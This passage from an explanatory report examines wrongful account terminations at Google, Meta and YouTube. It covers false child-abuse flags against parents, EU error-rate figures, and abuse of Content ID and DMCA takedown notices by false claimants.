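The same problem occurs on Meta's services. In March 2026, Meta flagged Camille Hanson's Facebook and Instagram accounts for deletion under its fraud and deception rules. She and her husband ran an English-teaching business on the two platforms, with nearly a million followers. The Next Web reports that in Europe such bans also extend to WhatsApp, which many people use to arrange work and childcare. A company can have good reason to remove a fraudster from all its services. But if it is wrong about the fraud, the person loses their customers and, on the same day, the app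 they would use to contact them.

### Penalties short of termination

Four lesser measures would have reduced the harm in many of these cases, though each fails in some situations:

| Measure | What the user keeps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Old email, photographs and files | Possessing the material is itself a crime |
| Data export | Copies of personal files | The loss is a phone number, an audience or purchases |
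| Suspending one service | Everything outside that service | The offender uses several services |
| Time limit | The account, once the period ends | The offender simply waits |

Read-only access suits most disputes about posts, because a user who cannot publish or send messages can do little harm by rereading old email. It does not suit someone who stores child abuse images, but a platform could still lock the suspect files and leave the rest readable while it investigates.

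Owners of terminated YouTube channels can already export their other Google data, but not their videos, which are often what a creator most needs. Enderman's fans rushed to save copies of his videos on another site. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google’s Account Locking Practices* reports that one of two fathers whose accounts Google closed over medical photographs recovered some of his data only because the police had received it. Platforms have to verify the owner before allowing an export, or a hijacker could download all of the owner's private data at once.

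When YouTube suspects that someone has hacked a channel, it temporarily pauses uploads, live streams, and changes to thumbnails and playlists, and may make recent videos private (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube halts uploads on suspected hacked channels, typically for 24 hours*). If YouTube confirms the hijacking, the limits stay until the owner secures the account.

The 30-day spam test applies the same idea to suspected offenders. Oberoi reports that creators cannot upload or comment during the test but can still appeal, and that YouTube terminates the channel if they do nothing.

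Time limits can also reduce the harm from mistakes that nobody discovers. If a person would have kept an account for another ten years, a wrongful termination takes away about 120 times as many days of use as a wrongful 30-day suspension. In October 2025, YouTube began letting some creators request a new channel one year after a termination. Bans had previously been for life. The new channel starts with no subscribers, and people terminated for copyright infringement can't apply. The offer is fairly generous to people who broke the rules, but someone terminated by mistake still loses a year of income from the channel and then has to rebuild an audience.

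These measures would do little against disposable spam accounts, and they have limits against determined offenders. The man who threatened the journalist ignored ten restrictions. Those restrictions were badly chosen, but it would be hard to argue that she should have waited to see whether another would work.

A platform can terminate an account without deleting its data at once. Camille Hanson received the message "All your information will be permanently deleted". YouTube gives creators a year to appeal a termination, and a platform that kept a closed account's data for at least that long could return everything if the termination turned out to be a mistake. Keeping the data would take some storage and raise privacy concerns, so owners who want it deleted sooner should be able to ask for that.

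## False accusations of child abuse at Google and Meta

When a platform finds what it believes to be child abuse images, it may close the person's account and report the person to the authorities. Google did both to two innocent fathers in February 2021. The New York Times identified them only by their first names: Mark, the San Francisco father whose phone backed up photographs of his toddler's infection, and Cassio, who lived in Houston.

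### From a doctor's request to a police inquiry

Mark took the photographs on a Friday night. His wife called an advice nurse, who asked for pictures for a doctor to review before a video appointment the next morning. She texted several close-ups from Mark's phone to her own and uploaded them to the clinic's messaging system. One of them included Mark's hand, which he had used to make the swelling easier to see. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, and the infection soon cleared up.

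Mark's phone had also copied the pictures to Google's servers. Google says it scans files only after a user takes an "affirmative action", but it counts a phone's automatic backup as one. A Google classifier then flagged Mark's pictures. Google had developed it in 2018 to find previously unseen abuse images, and had trained it on suspected abuse images from users' accounts, along with innocent pictures so that it would not flag photos of babies in the bath.

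Two days after Mark took the photographs, Google disabled his account over "harmful content" that it said might be illegal. The notice linked to a list of possible reasons, including child sexual abuse, and Mark guessed what had happened. He had once worked as an engineer on a large company's tool for removing videos and knew that people often check such systems' decisions, so he expected a reviewer to clear him. He explained the infection in an appeal, but Google rejected the appeal within days without giving a reason.

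Google had also reported Mark to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Within a week of the photographs, the San Francisco police had a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and every file he had stored with Google. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred. He tried to contact Mark, but Google had shut off Mark's phone number and email address. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021. He phoned the investigator, who told him the case was closed.

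Mark asked the investigator to tell Google he was innocent, but the investigator said there was nothing he could do. Mark appealed again and attached the police report, but Google refused. In mid-2022 it told him it was permanently deleting the account. He considered suing but decided it was probably not worth the $7,000 it might cost.

Cassio's case began a day after Mark's. His son also had an infection, and a paediatrician asked for photographs. Cassio's phone backed them up to Google Photos, and he sent them to his wife through Google's chat service. That autumn, a Houston detective called him in and quickly cleared him after seeing his messages with the paediatrician. Google still refused to return his account. A support representative told him that sending the pictures to his wife had broken the chat service's rule against exploiting children.

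Mark lost his phone service and more than ten years of email, contacts and photographs, including the record of his son's first years. The police had a copy of his account on a thumb drive, and he hoped to recover his files from it. Cassio lost a paid account that he had held for a decade. He was buying a house at the time, and his mortgage broker became suspicious when he asked to switch to a new email address, so his estate agent had to vouch for him.

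### What Google's reviewers saw

Human reviewers at Google looked at Mark's photographs and, like the classifier, took them for abuse, so a rule requiring human review would not have saved his account. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said the reviewers had detected no rash or redness in the photographs. EFF, the digital rights group, concluded that both Google's AI and its employees had failed.

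Lilley said Google had consulted paediatricians so that its reviewers would understand medical conditions that might appear in photographs. When reviewers examined the rest of Mark's account, they also found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video and could no longer watch it, but he thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. A Google spokeswoman said the company stood by its decisions on both fathers.

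The original flag was understandable, since the Times reporter who saw Mark's photographs described them as explicit pictures of a child's genitals. The video must have made him look guiltier, but it had the same kind of innocent explanation as the photographs: a parent had recorded his own family at home. The police had access to everything Google had on Mark and found no abuse.

The reviewers did not know that the nurse had asked for the photographs, and a swelling that worries a parent may not be obvious to a stranger. More training in childhood illnesses would help in some cases, but it would be simpler to ask the parent. A question would warn a real offender, but so does closing the account. Google could copy and lock the suspect files, report them, and then ask the owner for an explanation and a doctor's letter. It would have to check the letter with the clinic, because an offender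 could forge one.

It is unclear how many other parents this has happened to. Jon Callas, a technologist at EFF, said there could be tens, hundreds or thousands, and he suspected that most people would not publicise such an accusation. EFF noticed that Google accused the two fathers within a day of each other. That may be a coincidence, or Google's classifier or review process may have had a fault that week.

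### What US law requires

Section 2258A of title 18 of the United States Code requires online companies to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC when they learn of it on their services. The word "apparent" means that a company reports a suspicion and does not have to establish a crime. The section expressly does not require companies to monitor their users or search for such material, so Google scans by choice. If the law required scanning, defendants could argue that Google was searching on the government's behalf and needed a warrant.

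The law does not require a company to close an account that contains an illegal image. The company cannot knowingly keep hosting the image, but it can remove it and leave the rest of the account open. Once Google's reviewers had decided that Mark's photographs were apparent CSAM, the company had to report them. As EFF pointed out, Google chose to disable his email, photographs and phone service.

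A company that knowingly fails to report can face heavy fines, while a mistaken report has little consequence for it, so a cautious reviewer will report doubtful cases. That is reasonable if someone with better evidence examines the report before the user suffers serious harm. NCMEC can do only part of this. In 2021 it received 29.3 million reports and had 40 analysts to handle them, or about 2,000 reports a day for each analyst. Most reports concerned images already in circulation, so the analysts concentrated on new ones, which may show a child who is still in danger. This priority is sensible, but it means that a family photograph Google has misjudged is likely to get more attention than an old abuse image.

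In 2021 NCMEC alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new child victims, including Mark's and Cassio's sons. When Mark's wife learned that NCMEC could add such images to the hash lists that companies share, she deleted the photographs from her iPhone because she feared Apple would flag her account too.

The police eventually rejected the accusation, but their finding about whether there was evidence of a crime did not bind Google. A platform can prohibit lawful material under its own rules, and it is generally free to choose its customers. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who studies child abuse crimes, suspected that Google found it easier to refuse service than to decide which photographs of children are appropriate.

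Police sometimes drop cases for lack of evidence, so a police clearance does not always show that someone is innocent. Mark's investigator, however, wrote that no crime had occurred, after a search of far more material than a reviewer would normally see. Such a finding should at least lead a platform to reopen the case with a different reviewer. Kate Klonick, a law professor who writes about content moderation, thought companies needed a "robust process" for reinstating people they had wrongly flagged.

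### When a child uploads the video

In 2022, Google closed the account of a mother in Colorado, who needed weeks to find out why. Her nine-year-old son had used her old smartphone to upload a YouTube video of himself dancing naked. In August, Google refused to reconsider. It restored the account without telling her four months after closing it, when The New York Times asked about the case, according to Kashmir Hill's reporting, quoted in *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023).

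That December, Google changed its appeals process to tell people why it had suspended their accounts. Previously, it had cited only a "severe violation" of its policies. This is an improvement because parents cannot explain a video they do not know exists.

In 2023, the case of Jennifer Watkins, a medical worker in Australia, showed the limits of the change. Her seven-year-old twins used a tablet signed in to her Google account, and one of them uploaded a video of his bottom after a classmate dared him to. Google's software flagged it within minutes. An employee confirmed the flag, and Google reported the video to NCMEC, according to a New York Times story carried by the NZ Herald. Watkins lost her email, documents and photographs, and could no longer check her bank statements or get messages about her shifts.

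This time Google told her the reason was child exploitation. She explained what had happened, but Google rejected her repeated appeals. Because she paid for her account, she could write to customer service agents. They told her the video violated the rules even if the child had not understood what he was doing. After more than a month she contacted The New York Times. Google restored the account a day after a reporter asked about it, and accepted that nobody had uploaded the video maliciously.

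The agents were probably right that the video broke the rules. Dave Willner, who has worked on safety at several large technology companies, pointed out that people with a sexual interest in children also collect innocent pictures. That justifies removing the video quickly, whoever uploaded it, but not closing the mother's account. She had neither made nor seen the video, and removing it had already ended the risk that others would copy it.

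Users may often have innocent or foolish motives even when the software is right about the image. EFF cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts that the company had reported to the authorities, which found that about 75% of the users had shared the material without malicious intent. Some were teenagers who had sent intimate pictures to a boyfriend or girlfriend, and others had shared an obscene meme because they found it funny. The percentage is uncertain because the sample was small and Facebook's own data scientists judged the users' motives, but it would still be a serious mistake to assume that everyone who shared a confirmed image is an abuser.

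### Google's present rules

People at Google now review all newly identified CSAM before the company acts. They may look at the surrounding files and the account's metadata to choose a proportionate response, which can be milder than closing the whole account. Google may also scan that account, or related ones, more closely in future.

Letting reviewers choose among penalties would help parents like these more than promising human review, since a reviewer had also looked at Watkins's video. She had wondered why Google could not warn her first. But a reviewer who does not believe the innocent explanation can still close the account immediately.

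Google allows two appeals. A user who appeals agrees to let Google examine the account's data, and can send more information with the second appeal. Mark appealed within days, and again about ten months later when he had the police report. A parent who had used both appeals in the first week would have had none left by then. Google could solve this by allowing another appeal whenever someone has new evidence from the police or a doctor.

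Mistakes may also affect later decisions. Google keeps some confirmed CSAM, without the account details, to improve its detection software. If a reviewer wrongly confirms a medical photograph as CSAM, Google could use it to train the next classifier, which would be more likely to flag similar photographs. When Google accepts an appeal, it should therefore restore the account and also remove the photograph from its training data and hash lists.

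### Meta's bans from 2025 onwards

In mid-2025 many people complained that Meta had wrongly closed their Facebook and Instagram accounts, often over alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 people had contacted the BBC by August, according to its article *Angry, confused and worried about police*. One was a 21-year-old woman in Texas, whom the BBC called Lucia, who hoped to become a lawyer and work with young people in the justice system. She lost her Instagram account for just over two weeks, and Meta never told her which post had allegedly broken its rules.

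Other cases were similar. A nurse in a children's intensive care unit in California, whose work includes speaking up for children who have been assaulted, lost her Instagram account in July 2025, according to an ABC7 report in the AI Incident Database. In Boston 25 News' *50K users say Meta wrongly shut down their Facebook, Instagram accounts*, Tara Hanover said that Meta had permanently disabled her accounts over child sexual exploitation, and her teenage daughter's too.

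The former London teacher whose ban a human moderator reportedly upheld, whom the BBC called Ryan, was banned twice. Instagram restored his account and apologised after the first ban. Hours after the BBC asked Meta about his case, Meta banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. He got his Facebook account back two days later, but he was still blocked from Instagram when the BBC published its story. He feared that the police would come to his door.

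Complaints continued into 2026, though not all of the later ones were about child exploitation. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that when people appealed against mistaken bans, AI often decided the appeals too.

Meta also banned people for reasons other than child abuse, including a dress shop owner over "account integrity" and a cancer patient under its cybersecurity rules. The BBC's *'There is a problem'* reported that a petition against wrongful bans had more than 25,000 signatures in mid-2025. It had 36,000 by August and later more than 51,000. These signatures cannot be used to count false accusations of child abuse, because people signed over every kind of ban and nobody checked their cases.

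Journalists had more success than many users in getting accounts restored. Meta restored Lucia's account about seven hours after the BBC raised it, and the accounts of a Canadian businesswoman, banned for another reason, within a day. According to AARP, Meta says it cannot restore accounts disabled for severe violations, but it evidently does so when it decides there was no violation. The restorations are good evidence that these bans were mistakes, but not of how common such mistakes are, because reporters choose the most convincing cases.

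### What is known about the cause

In June 2025 Meta acknowledged a "technical error" that had suspended some Facebook Groups, but said it was not aware of a rise in mistaken account suspensions. It did not comment to the BBC on Lucia's or Ryan's case.

In July 2025 Meta said it had removed 635,000 accounts over sexualised comments and imagery involving children. South Korean lawmaker Choi Min-hee wrote that Meta's Korean office had told her of a worldwide crackdown on child exploitation, according to BGR's *If You Were Banned From Instagram, AI Might Be To Blame*. A crackdown could produce a wave of mistakes if Meta lowered a detection threshold or added a new detection signal, but Meta has not said that it did either.

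Meta also removes many accounts because of how their owners behave. Meta's *Our Work to Fight Child Exploitation on Our Apps* describes technology that looks for potentially suspicious activity related to children. Meta used it to remove more than 4 million accounts automatically in 2025. Meta has published no error rate for these removals, but if 1% were wrong, for example, 40,000 innocent people would have lost an account.

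Most users blame AI. *Incident 1219*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, reports that some experts consider overreliance on AI moderation a likely cause, and that Meta had not publicly explained the suspensions. Meta banned one British user for an unspecified breach of the community standards and rejected his appeal after two minutes. He concluded that no person had read it, which is a reasonable guess, although a hurried reviewer could be just as fast.

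Lucia wondered whether the software had misjudged a picture of her and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops. She also used the account to send videos to her younger sister. If Meta's software treats contact with children as suspicious, an older sister's affection might resemble grooming. This is also a guess that only Meta could confirm. Ryan's case suggests that AI was not the only problem, since a person reportedly examined his account and made the same mistake.

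### The children that scanning finds

The case for scanning is strong. Software found 99.57% of the content Google reported to NCMEC in the second half of 2025. People who exchange abuse images in private have no reason to report each other, so a platform that relied on users' complaints would probably miss nearly all of this material. Meta removed 13 million pieces of child exploitation content from Facebook and Instagram in the last quarter of 2025 and found more than 96% of it before anyone complained.

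Some reports lead police to abused children. In 2026 Google began translating reports into local languages for some police forces, and in Thailand this helped identify 47 victims from 43 reports, according to Brooks. A classifier can also find images of a child whom nobody has identified. In 2025 NCMEC received more than 182,000 reports involving AI-generated content. Google's software now labels such files so investigators can focus on children who may be in immediate danger.

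It is harder to say how many children scanning protects overall. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) concludes that EU countries identified thousands of children between 2022 and 2024, but many national totals include cases that did not come from scanning. Germany counted 19,344 children in 2024, including some whose cases had no connection with the internet. Austria counted only children identified through NCMEC reports. It received 18,276 reports that year and identified six children. Reports can also help convict abusers or stop images from circulating, so the number of children identified does not fully measure the value of reporting.

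These benefits come from detecting and reporting the images, not from keeping an account closed after the police have cleared its owner. Google could have restored Mark's account in 2022 without missing any of the victims in Thailand.

### Error rates reported in the EU

EU law generally protects the confidentiality of private messages. Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 made a temporary exception that let email and messaging companies scan for child abuse, provided they reported their errors and complaints every year. The reported figures cover chat messages like Cassio's but not photo backups like Mark's.

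The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023) gives the appeal figures for 2022, and the 2025 report gives the rest:

| | Appeals | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022 | 378 | 0 | 0% |
| Google, 2023 | 297 | 10 | 3.4% |
| Google, 2024 | 216 | 19 | 8.8% |
| Meta, 2022 | about 29,000 | about 3,700 | 12.8% |
| Meta, 2023 | about 254,500 | about 11,600 | 4.6% |
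| Meta, 2024 | about 76,900 | about 1,800 | 2.3% |

Google counts accounts and Meta counts individual items, so their figures are not comparable. Google restored no accounts in 2022. Its first successful appeals came the year after it changed the process, so the change may have helped, though the numbers are small. People also appeal these decisions far more often than ordinary removals. Google reported 503 EU accounts to NCMEC in 2024 and received 216 appeals, or about two for every five accounts, while about 3% of YouTube's video removals in early 2020 led to an appeal.

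Google receives so few appeals that it could examine each one thoroughly. If a specialist spent a full working day on each case, including a call to the family's doctor, 216 appeals would take one person about a working year. The worldwide number must be much larger, but Google has the resources to employ far more than one reviewer.

The companies' error rates are much harder to interpret, because each company measured something different:

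| | 2023 | 2024 | What the company measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Hash matches that reviewers rejected |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, out of all items it acted on |
| Yubo, a social app | 20% | 13% | Flags for new CSAM or grooming on which moderators took no action |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Account restrictions reversed on appeal |
| Microsoft | none | none | Too little data to calculate a rate |

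Google's low rate covers only hash matching, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the kind of classifier that flagged the two fathers. In 2024 Google's software matched 1,834 items and reviewers rejected 10. The remaining 1,824 equal the total number of CSAM items Google reported finding in EU messages that year, so that total apparently includes nothing found by a classifier. Yubo's figures are probably a better guide to how hard it is to identify new material, but they come from a much smaller service and combine images with conversations.

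Meta's rate counts only the mistakes that someone successfully appealed. Meta acted on about 1.5 million items in 2024 and restored 1,800. If people had appealed every decision and succeeded as often as those who did appeal (2.3%), Meta would have restored about 35,000. The real number of mistakes may well be lower, since innocent people are more likely to appeal, but shame probably keeps some of them from trying.

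Critics have also misread these figures. According to the European Commission, LinkedIn reviewed 75 files as potential CSAM in late 2021 and confirmed 31, only 6 of which were already known, so this was not simply a test of hash matching. EFF wrote instead that LinkedIn had matched 75 accounts with known CSAM. The 2025 figures leave out human review, so Yubo's 13%, for example, is already the software's own error rate, and reviewers should have caught many of those mistakes before anyone lost an account. In *Chat control evaluation report*, the former member of the European Parliament Patrick Breyer argues that this omission means the software must be even less accurate than the figures suggest.

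Breyer's criticism of the gaps in the data is better supported. No company gave separate error rates for each technology, and none used the EU's standard reporting form, which they said had arrived too late. Several countries sent incomplete figures or none. The European Commission admitted that it could not say definitively whether the scanning was proportionate, but concluded that there were no indications that it was disproportionate. With data this poor, the lack of such indications is weak evidence. The companies' own reports contain more detail. Correspondence in *Provider "reports on the processing of personal data"* (Meister, 2025) shows that the Commission released them to a journalist who requested them.

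### Whether the EU rules still apply

Regulation (EU) 2021/1232 expired on 3 April 2026, which left companies without a specific EU legal basis for scanning messages, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*. EU governments adopted a replacement on 23 July that runs until 3 April 2028, and scanning remains voluntary.

The new rules do not cover messages protected by end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can read. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) gives WhatsApp and Signal as examples of exempt apps. France voted for the rules but called the wording of this exclusion very broad, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026). Reports about EU users of chat, messaging and email services had already fallen from about 832,000 in 2023 to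 344,000 in 2024, and NCMEC partly blamed encryption for the wider decline in reports. Less scanning leads to fewer false accusations but also leaves more abuse undetected.

EU institutions are still negotiating a permanent law. The Commission's proposal includes an independent centre to verify suspected material. Such a centre could stop a mistaken report before it led to a police investigation. It would help someone get an account back only if the platform had to act on the centre's findings.

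## Copyright claims: Content ID, takedown notices and false claimants

A false copyright claim usually starts outside the platform, when someone claims material that belongs to somebody else or to nobody, whereas in the child abuse cases Google's own classifier and reviewers misjudged family pictures. YouTube handles copyright claims through two systems that people often confuse. A takedown notice is a legal demand under section 512, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) added to US copyright law in 1998. Content ID is YouTube's private system for matching uploads against music and video that rightsholders supply.

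| | Takedown notice | Content ID claim |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | US law | YouTube's agreements with rightsholders |
| Who can use it | Any copyright owner | A few thousand approved rightsholders |
| Usual result | Removal and a strike | The claimant takes the advertising income |
| Who answers a challenge | The claimant, who must go to court to keep the video down | The claimant, who can simply reinstate the claim once |

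### From notice to restoration

Section 512 gives platforms a "safe harbour", which protects them from paying damages for their users' copyright infringement if they meet certain conditions, including promptly removing material after receiving a proper notice. According to Google's *Complaint* (2023), from a lawsuit over false notices, the sender must identify the work and the alleged copy, give contact details, sign the notice and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender must also state that the notice is accurate, but the penalty of perjury covers only the claim to be acting for the copyright owner. Someone who owns a song and wrongly accuses a video of copying it therefore doesn't risk a perjury charge.

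Anyone who owns a copyright can send YouTube a takedown notice through a web form. Staff reject requests that look abusive or incomplete, but 86% of the videos reported through the form in the second half of 2023 were taken down, according to YouTube. The uploader of a removed video also receives a copyright strike, and YouTube can terminate a channel that has three strikes at the same time.

An uploader who thinks the removal was wrong can ask the claimant to withdraw the notice or send YouTube a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, that the removal was a mistake. The counter-notice must include the uploader's name and address and their acceptance of a US federal court's jurisdiction, and YouTube forwards these details to the claimant.

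Before forwarding a counter-notice, YouTube checks that the uploader has given the required details and explained their right to use the material. An explanation such as "I gave credit to the copyright owner" fails this check, because credit is not permission. Of the counter-notices against removals requested in the second half of 2023, YouTube forwarded 21% and rejected 76%.

Once YouTube forwards a counter-notice, the claimant has 10 business days to show that they have taken legal action. If they don't, YouTube restores the video. A false notice can therefore keep a video offline for two weeks, plus the time the uploader needs to write a counter-notice and YouTube needs to check it. A news report or a review of a new game can lose most of its value in that time.

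Creators can still send a counter-notice after YouTube has closed their channel. But YouTube locks them out of the web form, so they have to use email, fax or post.

### From match to claim

To use Content ID, a rightsholder gives YouTube a reference file, such as a recording or film. The software computes a fingerprint of the file, much as in hash matching, and looks for the same sounds or pictures in users' videos. When it finds a match, it makes a claim and applies the action the rightsholder chose in advance. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, the claimant can block the video, run advertisements on it or track how many people watch it. The action can differ by country.

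Rightsholders choose to run advertising on the video in more than 90% of claims. The video stays up, the uploader gets no strike, and the claimant takes the income, sometimes sharing it with the uploader. Grosse Ruse-Khan observes in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* that most debate about these systems has nevertheless been about blocking. For someone who makes videos for a living, losing the income from a popular video can be as serious as having it blocked.

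An uploader who disputes a claim sends the dispute to the claimant, not to YouTube. The claimant has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim, which lapses if they don't answer. If they reinstate it, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to release the claim or send a formal takedown notice. If YouTube blocks a video because of a claim, some uploaders can skip the dispute and appeal at once.

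A takedown notice moves the case from Content ID to the section 512 process. The uploader now risks a strike, not just the loss of the video or its income. Claimants can schedule the removal for seven days later, which gives the uploader time to avoid the strike by cancelling the appeal or deleting the video.

### What a match cannot prove

A fingerprint match can show that two videos contain the same recording, but not who owns it. YouTube says it is "not a court of law" and leaves the two parties to settle ownership.

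Content ID is therefore only as reliable as its reference files, because it can match footage correctly and still make a wrong claim if the file includes material the uploader doesn't own. In one case that YouTube describes, a news channel uploaded NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then made claims against other channels that showed the same footage, including NASA's own. A talk show can cause a similar mistake by uploading a whole episode that contains a film clip, because the software may then claim the film-maker's official copy.

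A match also doesn't show whether a use is lawful. In the United States, fair use lets people use parts of a work without permission for purposes such as criticism, depending on why they use it, how much they take and whether the use harms the market for the original. A film critic and a pirate may upload the same 40 seconds, and both clips will have the same fingerprint. EFF argued in a white paper that Content ID discourages fair use.

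YouTube considers fair use in some takedown requests. For example, if a company asks it to remove a video criticising the company's business because the video includes part of its commercial, YouTube may question the request. But in the second half of 2023 it refused only 0.42% of web form requests on such grounds. A successful counter-notice doesn't settle the legal question, because the video returns when nobody has gone to court.

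### Claims and disputes in 2025

Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. TorrentFreak, a news site that covers copyright disputes, took the figures from YouTube's latest transparency report. YouTube had approved 7,626 rightsholders to use the system, and the 4,454 who did accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube.

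YouTube reports that 99.63% of claims in the second half of 2023 were automatic and that rightsholders made the rest by hand.

Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the claims from 2025, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes:

12,840,608 × 0.6742 ≈ 8.66 million claims released

That is about one claim in 290. Uploaders also won 75% of the cases they appealed. Only 10,698 claims reached the stage at which the rightsholder had to sue or let YouTube restore the video, and fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit.

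The takedown web form receives far fewer claims than Content ID, but uploaders challenge those claims about 20 times as often. In 2025 they sent counter-notices against 9.9% of removals, or about 267,000.

### Why few disputes does not mean few errors

The 8.66 million released claims probably include some that were justified, because a claimant who ignores a dispute for 30 days loses the claim even if they own the music. The figure also leaves out the many wrong claims that go unchallenged. If 1% of the 2.49 billion undisputed claims were wrong, that would be another 24.9 million, almost three times the number released.

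People have good reasons not to dispute. Someone whose holiday video earns nothing may not care that a record company now runs advertisements on it. Someone who lives from their channel may care a great deal but be afraid of a strike. EFF made this argument when YouTube published its first copyright figures in 2021, and YouTube's own figures for the second half of 2023 support it:

| Stage | Number |
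|---|---|
| Disputes that uploaders lost | 1,405,147 |
| Lost disputes that they appealed | 84,665 |
| All appeals, including those that skipped the dispute | 179,008 |
| Appeals that uploaders won | 97,175 |
| Appeals that uploaders lost | 81,833 |
| Lost appeals in which the uploader cancelled or deleted the video | 68,347 |
| Lost appeals that ended in a removal | 13,486 |
| Counter-notices against those removals | 2,996 |

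After losing a dispute, 94% of uploaders gave up, although more than half of all appeals succeeded. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases. But if the others had appealed and only a quarter had won, about 330,000 more claims would have ended. Uploaders backed down in 84% of the appeals they lost, which let many of them avoid a strike. Some may have realised they were wrong, while others may have been right but unwilling to take the risk.

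A better way to find errors is to upload material whose legal status is already known. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this with several thousand private videos in *Out of Tune?*. Content ID claimed 45% of the videos it should not have claimed and missed 45% of those it should have. *Out of Tune?* attributes the wrongful claims mainly to "copyright trolls", who claim rights they do not have. Content ID also often ignored differences between countries' copyright terms, and it protected music from major labels better than music from independent ones.

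The share of all claims that are wrong can be far below 45%. If 95 of every 100 videos with music contain protected works and 5 contain free ones, these error rates would produce about 52 correct claims and 2 wrong ones. Only about 4% of the claims would be wrong, but almost half of the videos with free music would still be wrongly claimed.

Lawyers have drawn opposite conclusions from the dispute figures. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* treated the first figures as proof that YouTube blocks too much. A reply on the same site, *YouTube's First Copyright Transparency Report 2021*, pointed out that uploaders had disputed only 0.5% of Content ID claims, and that the share of unjustified claims depended largely on the claimant. The reply is right about the claimants, but its argument from the 0.5% figure is weaker, because fear of a strike discourages disputes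 whether or not the claims are accurate.

### Four false claimants

The software worked as designed in each of the following cases. A person gave it false information.

**Christopher Brady, 2019.** Brady, who lived in Nebraska, sent YouTube dozens of notices falsely claiming other people's videos. His targets included ObbyRaidz, a creator with 11,000 subscribers, and Kenzo, who had 443,000. After they received strikes, a message demanded $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin to withdraw the claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Settles Lawsuit With Alleged DMCA Extortion Scammer for $25,000*.

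Both creators posted evidence on Twitter, and YouTube removed the strikes and closed one of Brady's accounts. Tubefilter (2019) reports that he kept sending false notices for months afterwards and used at least 15 identities in all. YouTube also suspected him of making a false emergency call that sent police to one target's home, soon after the target sent a counter-notice containing the address.

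YouTube sued Brady, and the case ended in October 2019. He admitted sending the false notices, apologised, agreed to an injunction against further false claims and paid $25,000, which YouTube promised to a charity. It was unclear whether any of the creators would receive compensation.

**False notices in Bungie's name, 2022.** Bungie, the developer of the video game Destiny 2, encourages fans to post videos of the game but sometimes has them removed for breaking its rules. It had one of Nicholas Minor's videos removed after eight years online. Minor thought the takedown notice was fake and could not get any information from YouTube. He then created email accounts, posed as a Bungie employee and sent 96 false notices. He said he wanted to draw attention to how opaque the system was, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting Summary Judgment*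 (2024).

Minor succeeded in showing how easily someone could abuse YouTube's copyright takedown process. His false notices led YouTube to remove videos by well-known creators, and he also targeted Bungie's own channels. Some fans blamed Bungie, which had to investigate the notices itself. Minor admitted what he had done, and in June 2024 he agreed to a judgment of $8.1 million. TorrentFreak's *$8.1m Damages Agreed By YouTuber & Bungie For 96 Bogus DMCA Notices* explains that this was $150,000 for each of 54 Bungie works. The two sides agreed on the sum, so it isn't a court's estimate of the damage.

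Jose Teran and Webster Batista set up the company MediaMuv to collect advertising income from music they didn't own. They looked for Latin music that wasn't yet earning anyone money on YouTube and claimed more than 50,000 songs. They received about $23.4 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Arizona, in *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023).

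YouTube had never approved MediaMuv to use Content ID, but MediaMuv worked through an intermediary that had access. The two men used forged documents to convince the intermediary and YouTube that they owned the songs (TorrentFreak's *Man Pleads Guilty to $23m YouTube Content ID Scam*). The fraud lasted almost four years. Content ID's dispute process, which is for uploaders, couldn't easily stop it. A fan who posts a song knows they don't own it and has little reason to ask whether the claimant does. The musicians who owned the songs had received no claim to dispute.

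Teran went to prison for 70 months and Batista for 46. About 800 artists came forward, and the court ordered the men to pay them $3.37 million, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution*. That is about 14% of what the men took.

In a 2023 lawsuit, Google accused two men, Nguyen Van Duc and Pham Van Thien, of using at least 65 Google accounts to send thousands of false takedown notices. The notices targeted more than 117,000 web addresses in Google Search, mostly pages of shops that sold printed T-shirts, and Google suspected the men of targeting another half a million. The men apparently ran competing shops. They posed as Amazon, Elon Musk and the Los Angeles Lakers, among others.

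Google wrote in *Taking legal action to protect users of AI and small businesses* that the scheme had removed the websites of over 100,000 businesses and cost them millions of dollars. Google's complaint counts web addresses, and one shop can have hundreds, so the number of businesses was probably much lower.

The men never answered the lawsuit. In September 2024 the court barred them from sending false notices or opening Google accounts (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Google LLC v. Nguyen et al* (2024)). Google did not ask for money. TorrentFreak's *Google Wins Lawsuit Against Scammers Who ‘Weaponized’ DMCA Takedowns* casts doubt on whether the order will deter other scammers. It may not stop these two either, since they are believed to live in Vietnam and have used false names before.

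### How many notices are flawed

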